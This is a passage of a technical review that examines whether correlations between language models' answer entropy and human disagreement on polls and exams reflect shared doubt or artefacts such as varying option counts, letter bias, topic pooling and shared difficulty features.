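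A narrower range of option counts still has a considerable effect. In a set with 45 percent three-option, 33 percent four-option and 22 percent five-option questions, which averages 3.77 options as the Roper set does, random splits correlate at 0.47. The real range was probably wider, judging by the spread of the Kendall distances. A set of only two-option and five-option questions with the same average would give 0.81.

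None of this proves that option counts produced the Roper result. The August 2025 paper by Moore and colleagues gives the formula for plain entropy. It also describes the human figure as the entropy of the responses "after normalization", but its appendix uses that word for rescaling the shares to 100 percent after removing refusals. The authors point out that option counts vary across their Roper and Pew questions, whereas MMLU, the knowledge test on which they measured calibration, always has four options. They also dropped two questions from the sample that probably had more than 26 options each. Their analysis code is public and would show which formula they ran, but licensing terms prevented them from releasing the questions. Real poll answers also aren't random splits, and if people agree about as much on long lists as on short ones, option counts matter far less than in the thought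 experiment.

Anyone with access to the polls could check how much option counts matter without running a model. If a model's entropy depends only on the number of options, its correlation with human entropy cannot exceed the square root of the share of variance in human entropy that option counts explain. In the thought experiment that share is 76 percent, so the ceiling is 0.87. For option counts alone to produce a correlation of 0.5 on the Roper questions, they would have to explain at least a quarter of the variance in human entropy.

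Other survey researchers already correct for the number of answer options. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses normalised entropy for questions with unordered answers, because the number of options differs between them, and a separate measure for ordered scales. Moore and colleagues also switched to normalised entropy in their May 2026 comparison. This change may help explain why ProtoQA, with its varying option counts, showed only very weak correlations.

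But they did not fully correct the model's entropies. They divided choice entropy by ln k, which removes the effect of the number of options, but they divided whole-vocabulary and top-k entropy by the same constants for every question, so these measures can still grow as the list of options gets longer. In the thought experiment, normalising only the human entropies leaves a correlation of about 0.16. A very weak correlation on ProtoQA might therefore not require any shared doubt.

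### The census study and the letter A

The number of answer options could explain why doubt matches, but not why the answers differ. The measurement view attributes that difference to models' habit of favouring a particular answer letter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, revised 2024) is the best-known evidence for this habit. It tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The human answers came from about 3.2 million people.

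The researchers used normalised entropy, so the number of answer options could not explain their results. They first asked base models the questions with the options in the survey's own order. A given model's entropy hardly changed from one question to the next. People divide almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the models' entropies for the two questions were similar. Entropy depended much more on the model than on the question, and it was generally higher in larger models.

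The team then presented each question with its options in every order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many. For each model, they compared the average probability of the letter A with 1/k, the value for a model with no preference among k letters. Every model showed a substantial bias, which was particularly strong in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the team moved the label A to other positions in the list, so the letter itself mattered, not only its position.

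When each option's probability was averaged over the different orders, base models came out nearly uniform on every question, with a normalised entropy of about 1. The content of the questions therefore had little influence on their answers, but the models weren't necessarily unsure, since a model that always picks A with full certainty also averages out to uniform. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but mostly came no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest match, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

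The census study is weaker evidence about opinion polls than it appears, because its questions ask for personal facts. A model has no sex, income or health insurance, so it is reasonable for it to spread its probability evenly across the answers. Moore and colleagues excluded questions about personal experience for much the same reason. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did extend their work to several thousand opinion questions, and found that models looked most like whichever groups had the most balanced answers. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a model resembles, for example, Protestants or people on low incomes. But uncertainty alignment concerns differences between questions rather than between groups.

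### A model that never reads the question

Differences in the number of options, combined with a habit of favoring one letter, can reproduce the whole pattern, in which a model appears to share people's doubt but not their answers. A model could give A half its probability on every question, without reading the question, and divide the other half evenly among the remaining letters. Its entropy would be 0.69 nats with two options, 1.04 with three and 1.50 with six. These entropies would correlate at 0.87 with those of the random human distributions in the thought experiment. If the researchers had shuffled the options, the model would choose the most common human answer no more often than chance.

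Such a model would also explain why, on the Roper questions, the probability of the most likely token tracked human doubt less consistently than entropy did, even though real doubt should lower that probability. The imaginary model always gives its most likely token a probability of one half, and extra options only split the other half into smaller shares.

The smallest base model fits the description fairly well, since it chose answers at about the chance level. The best model fits it less well, because it beat even the higher estimate of chance, so the content of the questions must have influenced its answers. Option counts could still have raised its correlation, but they can't fully explain its behaviour.

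Normalising entropy would also bias the comparison for the imaginary model. The model's normalised entropy falls from 1 with two options to 0.84 with six, while the human average rises slightly, and the correlation becomes −0.18. Dividing by ln k, the maximum entropy for k options, removes the effect of option counts only when entropy grows in proportion to that maximum. Comparing only questions with the same number of options avoids the problem.

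### Letter and order effects in newer models

Strong recent models are much less sensitive to the order of options, at least when they know the answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with the options in their original order and then shuffled. Frontier models changed their answers on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the questions. Small models changed theirs on 25 to 30 percent, but lost about as many right answers as they gained, so their accuracy stayed almost the same.

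Models still show some preference for particular letters or positions when a question has no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave a Claude model scenarios about military escalation, each with five options in random order. Over 29,580 answers, the model chose the first option 22.1 percent of the time. The difference from the 20 percent expected without position bias is small but highly statistically significant. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers agree that such biases can be large but not on their direction, which varies between models. It adds that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove the bias.

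Small models show much larger effects on survey questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted a 3.5-billion-parameter model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models in the Moore studies are about that size or only a few times larger. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two options, such as the names of two presidential candidates, can greatly change a simulated population's answers and therefore their entropy.

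An order effect may cancel out over a whole test and still distort the results for single items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a model declined to answer when the options included "unknown". Using one fixed order of the options instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8 percent of the items switched between an answer and a refusal depending on the order alone. Uncertainty alignment is a correlation across items, so these changes affect it more than they affect an overall score.

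On the Roper questions, every model saw the options in one shuffled order. Suppose a model would split 70/30 in favour of yes based on content alone, an entropy of 0.61 nats. Suppose also that the letter A triples the odds of whichever option it labels.

- With yes at A, the split becomes 87.5/12.5 and the entropy falls to 0.38.
- With no at A, the split becomes 44/56 and the entropy rises to 0.69. The model's top answer is now no.
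- Averaging the two distributions gives 66/34, an entropy of 0.64 and yes as the top answer.

A single order can thus change both the doubt and the answer. But Moore and colleagues shuffled the options at random, so the order had no systematic connection with how much people disagreed. It would mostly add noise, which weakens a correlation. A fixed order is therefore a good explanation of low answer agreement but not of matching doubt. It also makes the ten models less independent than they look, since models that share a bias toward option A will make the same mistakes on the same questions.

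Averaging over orders doesn't remove a preference for a particular word, because the model favours that word in any position. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can be strongly biased towards "yes" or "no", depending on the model. Researchers can estimate this preference by giving the model a prompt with no content, and then divide it out.

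### Too even or too certain

Later work has revised the census study's picture of models that spread their answers almost evenly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 data sets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. Their score starts from the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

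score = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. If people answer 60/30/10 and a model predicts 50/30/20, the model's distance from people is 0.10, the even split's distance is 0.27, and the score is 62.5. In practice the team divided by the even split's average distance across the whole data set, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly, and the formula can't divide by zero.

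The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which is clearly better than guessing evenly but still closer to an even split than to people's answers. The best base model scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero. So a near-even split is no longer a fair description of models in general. But the comparison with the census study is loose, because Hu and colleagues asked models to predict other people's answers and had the instruction-tuned models state the percentages in words.

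SimBench also shows how scoring can create patterns. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, and made them worse where people were most divided. The change in score correlated with human entropy at −0.94. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that pushes a model towards a single preferred answer. That is probably right, but the scoring contributes too. When they divide by a data-set average, predicting an even split earns full marks on a question that divides people evenly and loses marks where people agree. A base model that predicted an even split on every question would therefore seem to do well on divisive questions, even if it couldn't tell which questions were divisive.

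Instruction-tuned models often have the opposite problem. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities on opinion questions with the percentages it gives when asked how people would answer. The token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, while the stated percentages are closer to the human distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, from an experiment that paired each of 20 opinion questions with five personas and ran each combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. The average entropy was 9 percent of the maximum.

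If a model looks evenly split on every question, or certain on every question, its doubt varies little, so there is little for human doubt to correlate with. This may partly explain why instruction-tuned models matched human doubt less closely than base models in the May 2026 comparison. The lack of variation works against the measurement view, because it makes a real match harder to see.

### Topics pooled into one correlation

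The Roper sample covered ten broad topics, including health, technology, the media and personal values. Moore and colleagues calculated one correlation across all of them. If people and models both have higher entropy on the same topics, the pooled correlation can be high even when the two are unrelated within every topic.

Suppose half the questions are about technology and half are about values. Within each topic, human and model entropy each have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and are unrelated. If both averages are 0.4 nats higher for technology, the correlation across all questions is 0.5. A model could produce this correlation by having higher entropy on technology questions in general, even if its entropy doesn't track which of them divide people. Pooling the topics can also weaken or hide a positive correlation within each one if human entropy is higher for technology and model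 entropy is higher for values.

Moore and colleagues took this precaution in the other half of the same study, where they tested calibration on MMLU and analysed each subject separately because results varied so much between subjects. They didn't do so for the polls. Polls also reuse formats, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a shared format could have the same effect as a shared topic.

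A model that is less sure about the subjects that divide people does share something with them, so it would be too strong to call a topic-level match spurious. But the similarity is only at the level of subjects, and readers will naturally take a correlation across thousands of questions to mean a match on individual questions.

### Matches that option counts cannot explain

The Coane questions provide the most direct evidence against the measurement view, because human and model entropy correlated on them even though every question has four options. Each prompt began with two solved examples whose answers were C and B, which may have made models favour those letters. But the examples were the same for every question, so they gave the model no information about which questions would divide people.

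However, the match was weaker on the Coane questions than on the Roper ones, and only sporadic on the Cambridge reading questions, which also have four options each. These results are compatible with a modest real match that looked larger on the Roper questions because their option counts varied, though the question sets differ in many other ways.

Further support comes from tasks in which every item offers the same choices. The facial-expression and photograph classifiers in earlier experiments chose from a fixed list of labels, and the entailment items always had three options. All of these produced positive correlations, although many were small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the simplest case, because each of its 14 tasks asks only whether a label applies to a text. For each text, it measures disagreement among 13 models as

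2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that apply the label. The figure is 0 if all the models agree and reaches 0.5 if they divide evenly. In the tasks with more reliable human coding, it averaged 0.075 on texts where three human coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the less reliable tasks it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. With two choices throughout, the number of options can't be responsible. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the texts that divided people. Each average combines seven tasks, however, so tasks that were difficult throughout could account for some of the gap.

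Single models show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) sorts texts by how concentrated a model's probabilities are, measured as one minus normalised entropy, and checks how often people agreed about them. On BABE, a collection of news sentences labelled for bias, human agreement rose with concentration for two commercial models. For the open-weight Qwen3-32B, the relation was weaker and uneven. On a set of hate-speech comments, human agreement was irregular in the middle of the range for all the models, but it was always highest on the texts where the model's probabilities were most concentrated.

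Perhaps the strongest evidence against the measurement view comes from a test in which people and models used different formats. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) used 961 pairs of chatbot answers, and several people had chosen the better answer in each. When a model instead scored each answer separately on a rating scale, the spread of its scores showed weak correlations with disagreement among people about the pair. A shared list of options can't have produced these correlations. On another data set, people and models both rated five qualities of each text from 0 to 4. The spread of the models' ratings correlated weakly with the spread of people's ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not at all for complexity and verbosity. If a shared scale were enough to create a match, all five qualities should have shown one.

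These findings rule out the strongest version of the view, that the match comes entirely from mixing short and long lists of options. But they don't support correlations as large as the Roper ones, because most correlations are well below 0.5 when the number of options is constant.

### Noise can hide a real match

Measurement can also make a correlation too small. If either entropy contains random error, the observed correlation will tend to fall below the true one. Psychologists correct for this with the formula

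corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of human measure × reliability of model measure)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't random error. Take the 0.32 for Gemma 2 9B on the Coane questions. If the human entropies had a reliability of 0.8 and the model's a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.32 / √0.48, or about 0.46. These reliabilities are only illustrative, since Moore and colleagues report none. With values of 0.95 and 0.9, the result would be just 0.35.

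Researchers can estimate both figures. For people, they can split the respondents randomly in half and calculate each item's entropy in each half. If the two sets of entropies correlate at r, the reliability for the full group is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.67 between halves implies a reliability of 0.80. Reliability would be close to 1 for the Pew questions, which each have thousands of respondents, and much lower for the entailment experiment, which has five judgements per item. A model gives the same probabilities each time for the same prompt, so researchers can't measure its reliability by repeating the prompt. Its reliability depends on how consistent its entropies stay when researchers change the order of the options or the wording of the instructions.

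Correcting for noise reasonably answers the objection that the correlations are small, but it doesn't address whether they are spurious, because the formula would also enlarge a correlation that came entirely from option counts. The correction also assumes that the errors in the human and model measurements are unrelated, which may not be true if option counts and shared formats affect both. It makes sense to remove those influences first and then correct for noise.

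### Checks that would settle the question

The Roper questions could decide most of this, since the sample is large enough to divide into smaller groups.

- **Normalise both entropies.** Researchers should divide the human entropy and the choice entropy by ln k, and not rely on whole-vocabulary or top-k measures divided by a constant.
- **Compare questions with the same number of options.** This is the most decisive check. With 600 two-option questions, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.08 in either direction. If the Roper correlations fell to that level within each option count, the match there would be an artefact.
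- **Average over option orders.** Each option should appear once in every position. Researchers should report both the entropy of the averaged distribution and the average of the separate entropies, because a large difference between the two reveals a model that follows letters.
- **Analyse each topic separately.** A correlation that survives within topics can't come from differences between them.
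- **Remove the question and keep the options.** If a model's entropies track human doubt equally well when it sees only the list of answers, the wording of the questions contributes nothing to the match.

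## Second view: the same features of a question make it hard for both

Suppose the correlations on the Roper questions survived all these checks. People and models would then share some real doubt, but its cause might lie in the questions. A petrol car and an electric car both slow down on the same steep hills, although their engines have little in common. Some questions may likewise be hard for almost any answerer. The argument runs as follows:

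1. Questions differ in features such as how obscure the facts are, how ambiguous the wording is, how close the distractors come to the right answer, and how many steps the solution takes.
2. These features raise doubt in any answerer who learned from similar material.
3. People and language models did learn from similar material, because models train mostly on text that people wrote.
4. Human doubt and model doubt will therefore rise and fall together across questions.

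This view doesn't require people and models to work alike internally, and it allows their answers to differ. If a fact is so obscure that neither has much reason to prefer any option, a person may pick a name they half remember, while a model may pick option A because it tends to. The argument depends mostly on its second step, which says that the same features make a question hard for any answerer. That is a strong claim, since some features cause difficulty only for people or only for models.

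### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose that one feature, such as the rarity of a fact, correlates at 0.6 with human doubt and at 0.5 with model doubt, and that the two have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The partial correlation measures what is left after removing the feature's contribution to both:

partial correlation = (r_HM − r_HF × r_MF) / √((1 − r_HF²)(1 − r_MF²))

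Here H is human doubt, M is model doubt and F is the feature. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the partial correlation is zero and the feature explains the whole match. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the partial correlation is 0.15 / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.22. People and models would then share something besides this feature, perhaps a second feature or a similar way of representing the question.

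Several weak causes can add up. Three unrelated features that each correlate at 0.4 with human doubt and 0.3 with model doubt produce a correlation of 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. A feature that raises doubt in people but lowers it in models reduces the total. As with option counts, there is a ceiling. A set of features can't produce a correlation higher than

√(share of human variance explained × share of model variance explained)

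For example, features of the questions would have to explain half the variance in human doubt and half in model doubt to produce the correlation of 0.5 found on the Roper questions.

A small correlation that remains after controlling for a feature is weak evidence of another shared cause, because researchers rarely measure a feature perfectly. If 30 percent of the variance in the rarity measure were random error, the partial correlation in the first example would be about 0.11, even though rarity was the only shared cause.

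### Predicting difficulty from features

Exam boards have long wanted to know how hard a question is before anyone sits the exam. Trying out new questions on students is slow and expensive, so psychometricians try to predict difficulty from the features of the question, a practice known as item-difficulty modelling. Much of it goes back to the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) credits this model with the idea that several cognitive operations combine to make an item difficult. It replaces the separate difficulty of each item in the Rasch model with a sum:

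b = c + q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

Each q is the number of times the item requires a particular operation, each η is the difficulty that the operation adds, and c is a constant. Suppose c is −1, a multiplication adds 0.5 and a unit conversion adds 0.8. An item with two multiplications and one conversion has a difficulty of 0.8, and a student of ability 0 has a 31 percent chance of solving it. An item with a single multiplication has a difficulty of −0.5, and the same student has a 62 percent chance of solving it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the model needs far fewer parameters than one that estimates each item's difficulty separately.

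Fischer's version is strict because it treats any two items that require the same operations as equally hard. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the development from Fischer's version to a more general framework that Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004. Later versions include an error term for difficulty that the listed features don't explain.

The psychologist Susan Embretson turned the idea into a method of designing tests called the cognitive design approach. A test designer starts with a theory of the mental steps a task requires, writes items that require more or fewer of those steps, and checks whether difficulty changes as predicted. In 1983 Embretson also distinguished the processes that produce an answer (construct representation) from the way scores correlate with other measures (nomothetic span). The distinction applies to uncertainty alignment, which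 is a correlation and so doesn't identify the processes behind doubt in either people or models.

The success of such predictions varies widely. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, cite a 1981 study of reading tests in which surface features of the passages, questions and options accounted for about three quarters of the variation in difficulty. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) comes close to that for mathematics. It simulates students who make different kinds of mistakes and explains 69 percent of the variance, up from 53 percent for the best earlier method.

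Asking a language model directly how hard a question is works less well. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam. The best rank correlation between a model's ratings and the difficulty for students was 0.37, and all the models rated the questions as easier than they were for students. Wang and colleagues asked models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. They scored the results with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 reached 0.578, while ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on the task, reached 0.625. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, perhaps because few of the questions were hard for it.

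Difficulty for models is even harder to predict from the text. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in the MMLU knowledge test. They then tried to predict it from nine features of the question, including word rarity, sentence structure, negation and the length of the reasoning chain. Together these explained 3.6 percent of the variance. Features of the answer options explained about 7 percent, and a neural text encoder given the whole item explained about 13 percent. The subject of the question alone explained slightly more than the encoder did.

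Paquin and Jain attribute this to the variety of the test, which combines 57 subjects. They cite a 1987 study by Embretson and Douglas Wetzel as evidence that researchers usually explain 10 to 30 percent on more uniform tests. Noise in the difficulty estimates can't be the reason, since estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99.

Medical questions lead to a similar conclusion. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) notes that surface complexity and the meaning of the text have predicted difficulty for people fairly weakly. For models, *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares 894 particularly hard items with the rest of a test set. The hard items were much longer, with a median of 61 words against 27, but only because they came disproportionately from certain data sets. Compared with other questions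 from the same data set, they looked ordinary.

### Students and models on the same exams

Another approach is to have models answer the questions and test whether their uncertainty predicts difficulty for students. In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) did this with 451 questions from a biopsychology course at the University of Groningen. On average, about 268 students had taken each exam, and 70 percent of them answered a typical question correctly. The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 in two sizes and Yi 34B. The researchers gave each model every question with its options in all six possible orders, then averaged the probabilities before calculating entropy.

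The entropy of the students' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with that of the models. Every question had three options, so differences in the number of options can't explain the correlation. The correlations varied with the type of question and changed when the researchers looked only at questions the model answered correctly. Confident mistakes are a likely reason for this change, since they give a model low entropy even on questions that divide students. The weakest and strongest of the four models matched the students less closely than the two in between.

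Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim followed up with *Are You Doubtful?* (2024), in which they trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate the share of students who would answer each question correctly. Its inputs were features of the text, the answers of nine open-weight models, or both. The test material was an enlarged set of 819 biopsychology questions, 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 793 Cambridge reading questions. The table gives the root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a prediction error. The first column is the error from always predicting the average.

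| Exam | Average only | Text features | Model features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 0.1667 | 0.1479 | 0.1460 | 0.1359 |
| Medical licensing | 0.3110 | 0.3066 | 0.3034 | 0.2864 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.1833 | 0.1843 | 0.1754 | 0.1654 |

On biopsychology, text features explained about 21 percent of the variance in difficulty (1 − (0.1479/0.1667)²), model features 23 percent, and both together 34 percent. If the two kinds of feature had carried separate information, the total would have been about 45 percent, so they overlapped by roughly 11 percentage points. The models' answers added about 12 points that the text features missed. This rules out the simplest version of the second view, in which an item's vocabulary and topic explain everything that models share with students.

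A subtler version of this view could still be true. The text features were only word counts and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so better features might account for the other 12 points. The split is also rough. On the other two exams, the combination explained more variance than the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that a few hundred questions are too few to divide the variance precisely.

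"Uncertainty" is a misleading name for the model features that Zotos and colleagues use, because both features mix doubt with being right. The main one is the average probability that a model places on the correct answer, and the other is how often it chooses that answer across different orders of the options. A model that puts 0.90 on a distractor and 0.05 on each of the other two options has an entropy of only 0.39 nats, while a model that splits its probability evenly has the maximum of 1.10. Yet the first model gives the correct answer 0.05 and the second gives it 0.33, so by the main feature the confidently wrong model is the more "uncertain" one. The follow-up is therefore good evidence of shared difficulty but much weaker evidence of shared doubt. The link is loose even for difficulty, and *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026)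 warns against assuming that a model's uncertainty reflects what people find hard.

The results also give a rough estimate of how much known features could explain. Text features accounted for about 21 percent of the variance in difficulty for students on biopsychology, and the text encoder accounted for about 13 percent of the variance in difficulty for models on MMLU. If the figures for doubt were similar, these features could produce a correlation between human and model doubt of at most √(0.21 × 0.13), or about 0.17. That is well below the correlations of 0.5 on the Roper questions and 0.32 for Gemma 2 9B on the Coane general-knowledge questions. The estimate combines two different tests and uses difficulty in place of doubt. Still, any explanation of those correlations by features of the questions has to rely mainly on features that nobody has measured yet.

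### Rare facts

Zotos and colleagues themselves suggest that one such feature is how specialised the required knowledge is. Basic knowledge, such as what a neuron is, appears more often in a model's training text, and students are more likely to know it. The evidence for models is strong. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in training and in many languages. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts the training documents that contain the answer to each question, and reports that the model was more than twice as accurate when the answer was in more than 50 documents as when it was in five or fewer.

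There is also some evidence that the things people encounter often are the ones models encounter often. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares the number of views of a Wikipedia page with the probability that models assign to the name of its subject. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models.

The same work shows that popularity can mislead, because the correct option is often less popular than the distractors. A question about the capital of Australia is hard partly because Sydney is more famous than Canberra. A famous distractor should tempt people and models towards the same wrong answer, but when neither knows a fact, both have to guess, and their guesses may differ. The second view therefore predicts that people and models will answer differently for only some causes of difficulty.

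Quiz results provide evidence against rarity as a shared cause. On the Japanese questions in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well either way. The human results came from buzzer quizzes with players of unknown skill, who may know many things that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a similar gap on French trivia. Five French speakers gradually did worse as questions went from beginner to expert level. On the topics that models knew least about, the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. Even the beginner questions were too hard for them, so their scores could hardly fall as people's did. Rarity in text can make a question hard for both only if people also rarely come across what is rarely written about, and that may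 not be true of everyday local knowledge.

### The fan effect

Knowing more about something can also make recall harder. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people learn 26 sentences that each placed a person somewhere, such as a hippie in a park. When a person appeared in several places, participants took longer to judge whether they had learned a given sentence. Psychologists call this the fan effect. Anderson (1983) explains it with a network of linked concepts, in which activation spreads from a concept along all its links. The more links there are, the less activation each receives and the longer retrieval takes.

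In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in six models. In their first experiment, a model received a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, then completed a sentence about whether a particular bird was "present" or "absent". The researchers expected typical birds to cause more doubt because they resemble many others. As expected, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability the more typical the bird was, when the bird was missing from the list. In the second experiment, which recreated Anderson's experiment with occupations and places, both models were less sure that a person was absent from a place when the list contained more facts about that person.

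If this result is sound, it supports the second view, because the number of associations would increase doubt in both people and models, although Anderson's mechanism has no obvious role in a model with the whole list in its prompt. But the evidence is weak. The other four models showed no significant effect, and the two positive results aren't independent, because SOLAR was built from Mistral. Roberts and colleagues excluded low-probability answers using cut-offs they chose after looking at the data. They also found no such effect for items on the list, whereas people show it for both learned and new sentences.

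### Ambiguity, similar options and long solutions

Ambiguous wording should make any careful reader less certain, because each interpretation supports a different answer. In the classification results, models disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided human coders, which is consistent with this view. Zotos and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the number of ambiguous medical terms in a medical exam question helped explain how complex it was for people to answer.

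Short-answer grading is a counterexample. According to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, the questions on which human graders disagree are not necessarily the ones that models grade badly. Models also do poorly on some questions that people grade consistently, partly because of children's spelling. But grading errors don't directly measure doubt, so the models may still have been less certain where the graders disagreed.

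The evidence that similar options make a question harder is surprisingly weak. Zotos and colleagues measured how close the wrong options were in meaning to the correct answer. On all three exams, this measure alone predicted difficulty worse than always guessing the average. A text encoder may be a poor judge of which options compete, because it tends to treat opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" as similar, while a student who knows the topic won't confuse them. Paquin and Jain had more success predicting which questions are difficult for models. Features of the options predicted this about twice as well as features of the question did.

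Longer solutions make questions harder for models. Paquin and Jain measured the longest chain of reasoning operations in each science and mathematics question. For a model of average ability, an increase of one standard deviation lowered the log-odds of knowing the answer by 0.30. With a guessing floor of 25 percent, this lowers the chance of success from 62.5 to about 57 percent. The effect is modest and in the same direction as the one Fischer assumes when modeling people. It was slightly larger for stronger models.

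### Difficulties that belong to people

The second view applies only to some sources of human difficulty, because others affect models less or not at all. The sentence "The nurse the doctor the patient trusted hired left" is grammatical, but most people lose track of which noun goes with which verb. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that larger models understand such sentences better than people do. A person has to hold the unfinished parts in memory, while the whole sentence stays available to a model. Students may also rush the last questions in an exam because they are short of time, but this pressure doesn't affect a model that answers each question separately.

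The view can accommodate these cases if it covers only features that limit the information available to any answerer, such as a rare fact or an ambiguous sentence. It would then exclude memory load and time pressure, which come from the limits of a particular kind of answerer. Uncertainty alignment should then be strong when questions are hard because of what they ask, and weak when they are hard because of what people can hold in mind.

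Results so far only partly fit the prediction. Moore and colleagues found a clearer match on general knowledge than on Cambridge reading questions, where people have to keep a long passage in mind. In the follow-up by Zotos and colleagues, model features also explained more of the variance on biopsychology (23 percent) than on Cambridge reading (8 percent). But they explained only 5 percent on the medical licensing exam, which requires a lot of knowledge. Its questions follow strict guidelines, which may leave less variation for any feature to explain.

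Brant and colleagues found that mathematics questions with figures were easier for Brazilian students than those without, but the models rated both kinds about equally hard. The models had only written descriptions of the figures, so they missed whatever help a diagram provides. No similar explanation is known for the result in *The Shared Word* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 Dutch word puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. A manual check didn't reveal a single cause.

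### What counts as a feature

The second view is impossible to refute if "feature" can mean anything, because a supporter could explain any correlation by saying that the questions share some property that makes them hard for both people and models. In the extreme case, the property is "being a question that divides both people and models", which explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers should list the features in advance and measure them without using people's or models' answers. They can then calculate the partial correlation between human and model doubt on new questions, controlling for those features. A large partial correlation would count against the list, though a supporter could always propose a longer one.

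An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could write pairs of questions that differ in one feature, such as the same question about a well-known river and a little-known one, and give them to people and models. If changing the feature raised doubt in both by similar amounts across many pairs, that would show it is a common cause. If the change affected only people or only models, researchers could rule that feature out as a common cause.

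Opinion polls are the hardest case for this view to explain. Most of the well-supported features, such as rare facts and long solutions, apply to questions with a right answer. They can't easily explain why some questions about values or the media divide people more than others, yet the largest correlations between human and model entropy come from polls. Vague wording, unfamiliar topics and evenly balanced arguments are plausible alternative explanations.

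But unlike the length of a text, the balance between its arguments depends on the reader. Two arguments are evenly balanced only for someone who gives them similar weight, and two options are close only for someone who has trouble telling them apart. If people and models find the same arguments balanced, they already represent the question similarly in some respect, which makes the second view hard to distinguish from the third.

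## Third view: people and models represent questions in similar ways

A poll question about raising the retirement age might set fairness to younger workers against hardship for manual labourers. If a person and a model both give these considerations nearly equal weight, both will be unsure. They may still choose different answers, because a small difference in how they weigh the considerations is enough to change a close decision.

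The strong form of the third view holds that people and models organise the content of a question in similar ways, so doubt arises in both for the same reason. People often confuse this with the weaker claim that a model trained on human text has stored information about what people find hard or disputed. For example, a model could assign 99 percent probability to Canberra as the capital of Australia and also have stored the fact that many people say Sydney. For that question, the weak claim would be true and the strong claim false, because the model has almost no doubt.

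The strong claim would explain uncertainty alignment directly, but the weak claim needs an extra step, because stored information about people's doubt can raise a model's entropy only if it affects the model's own probabilities. Most of the evidence for either claim comes from probes.

### How a probe works

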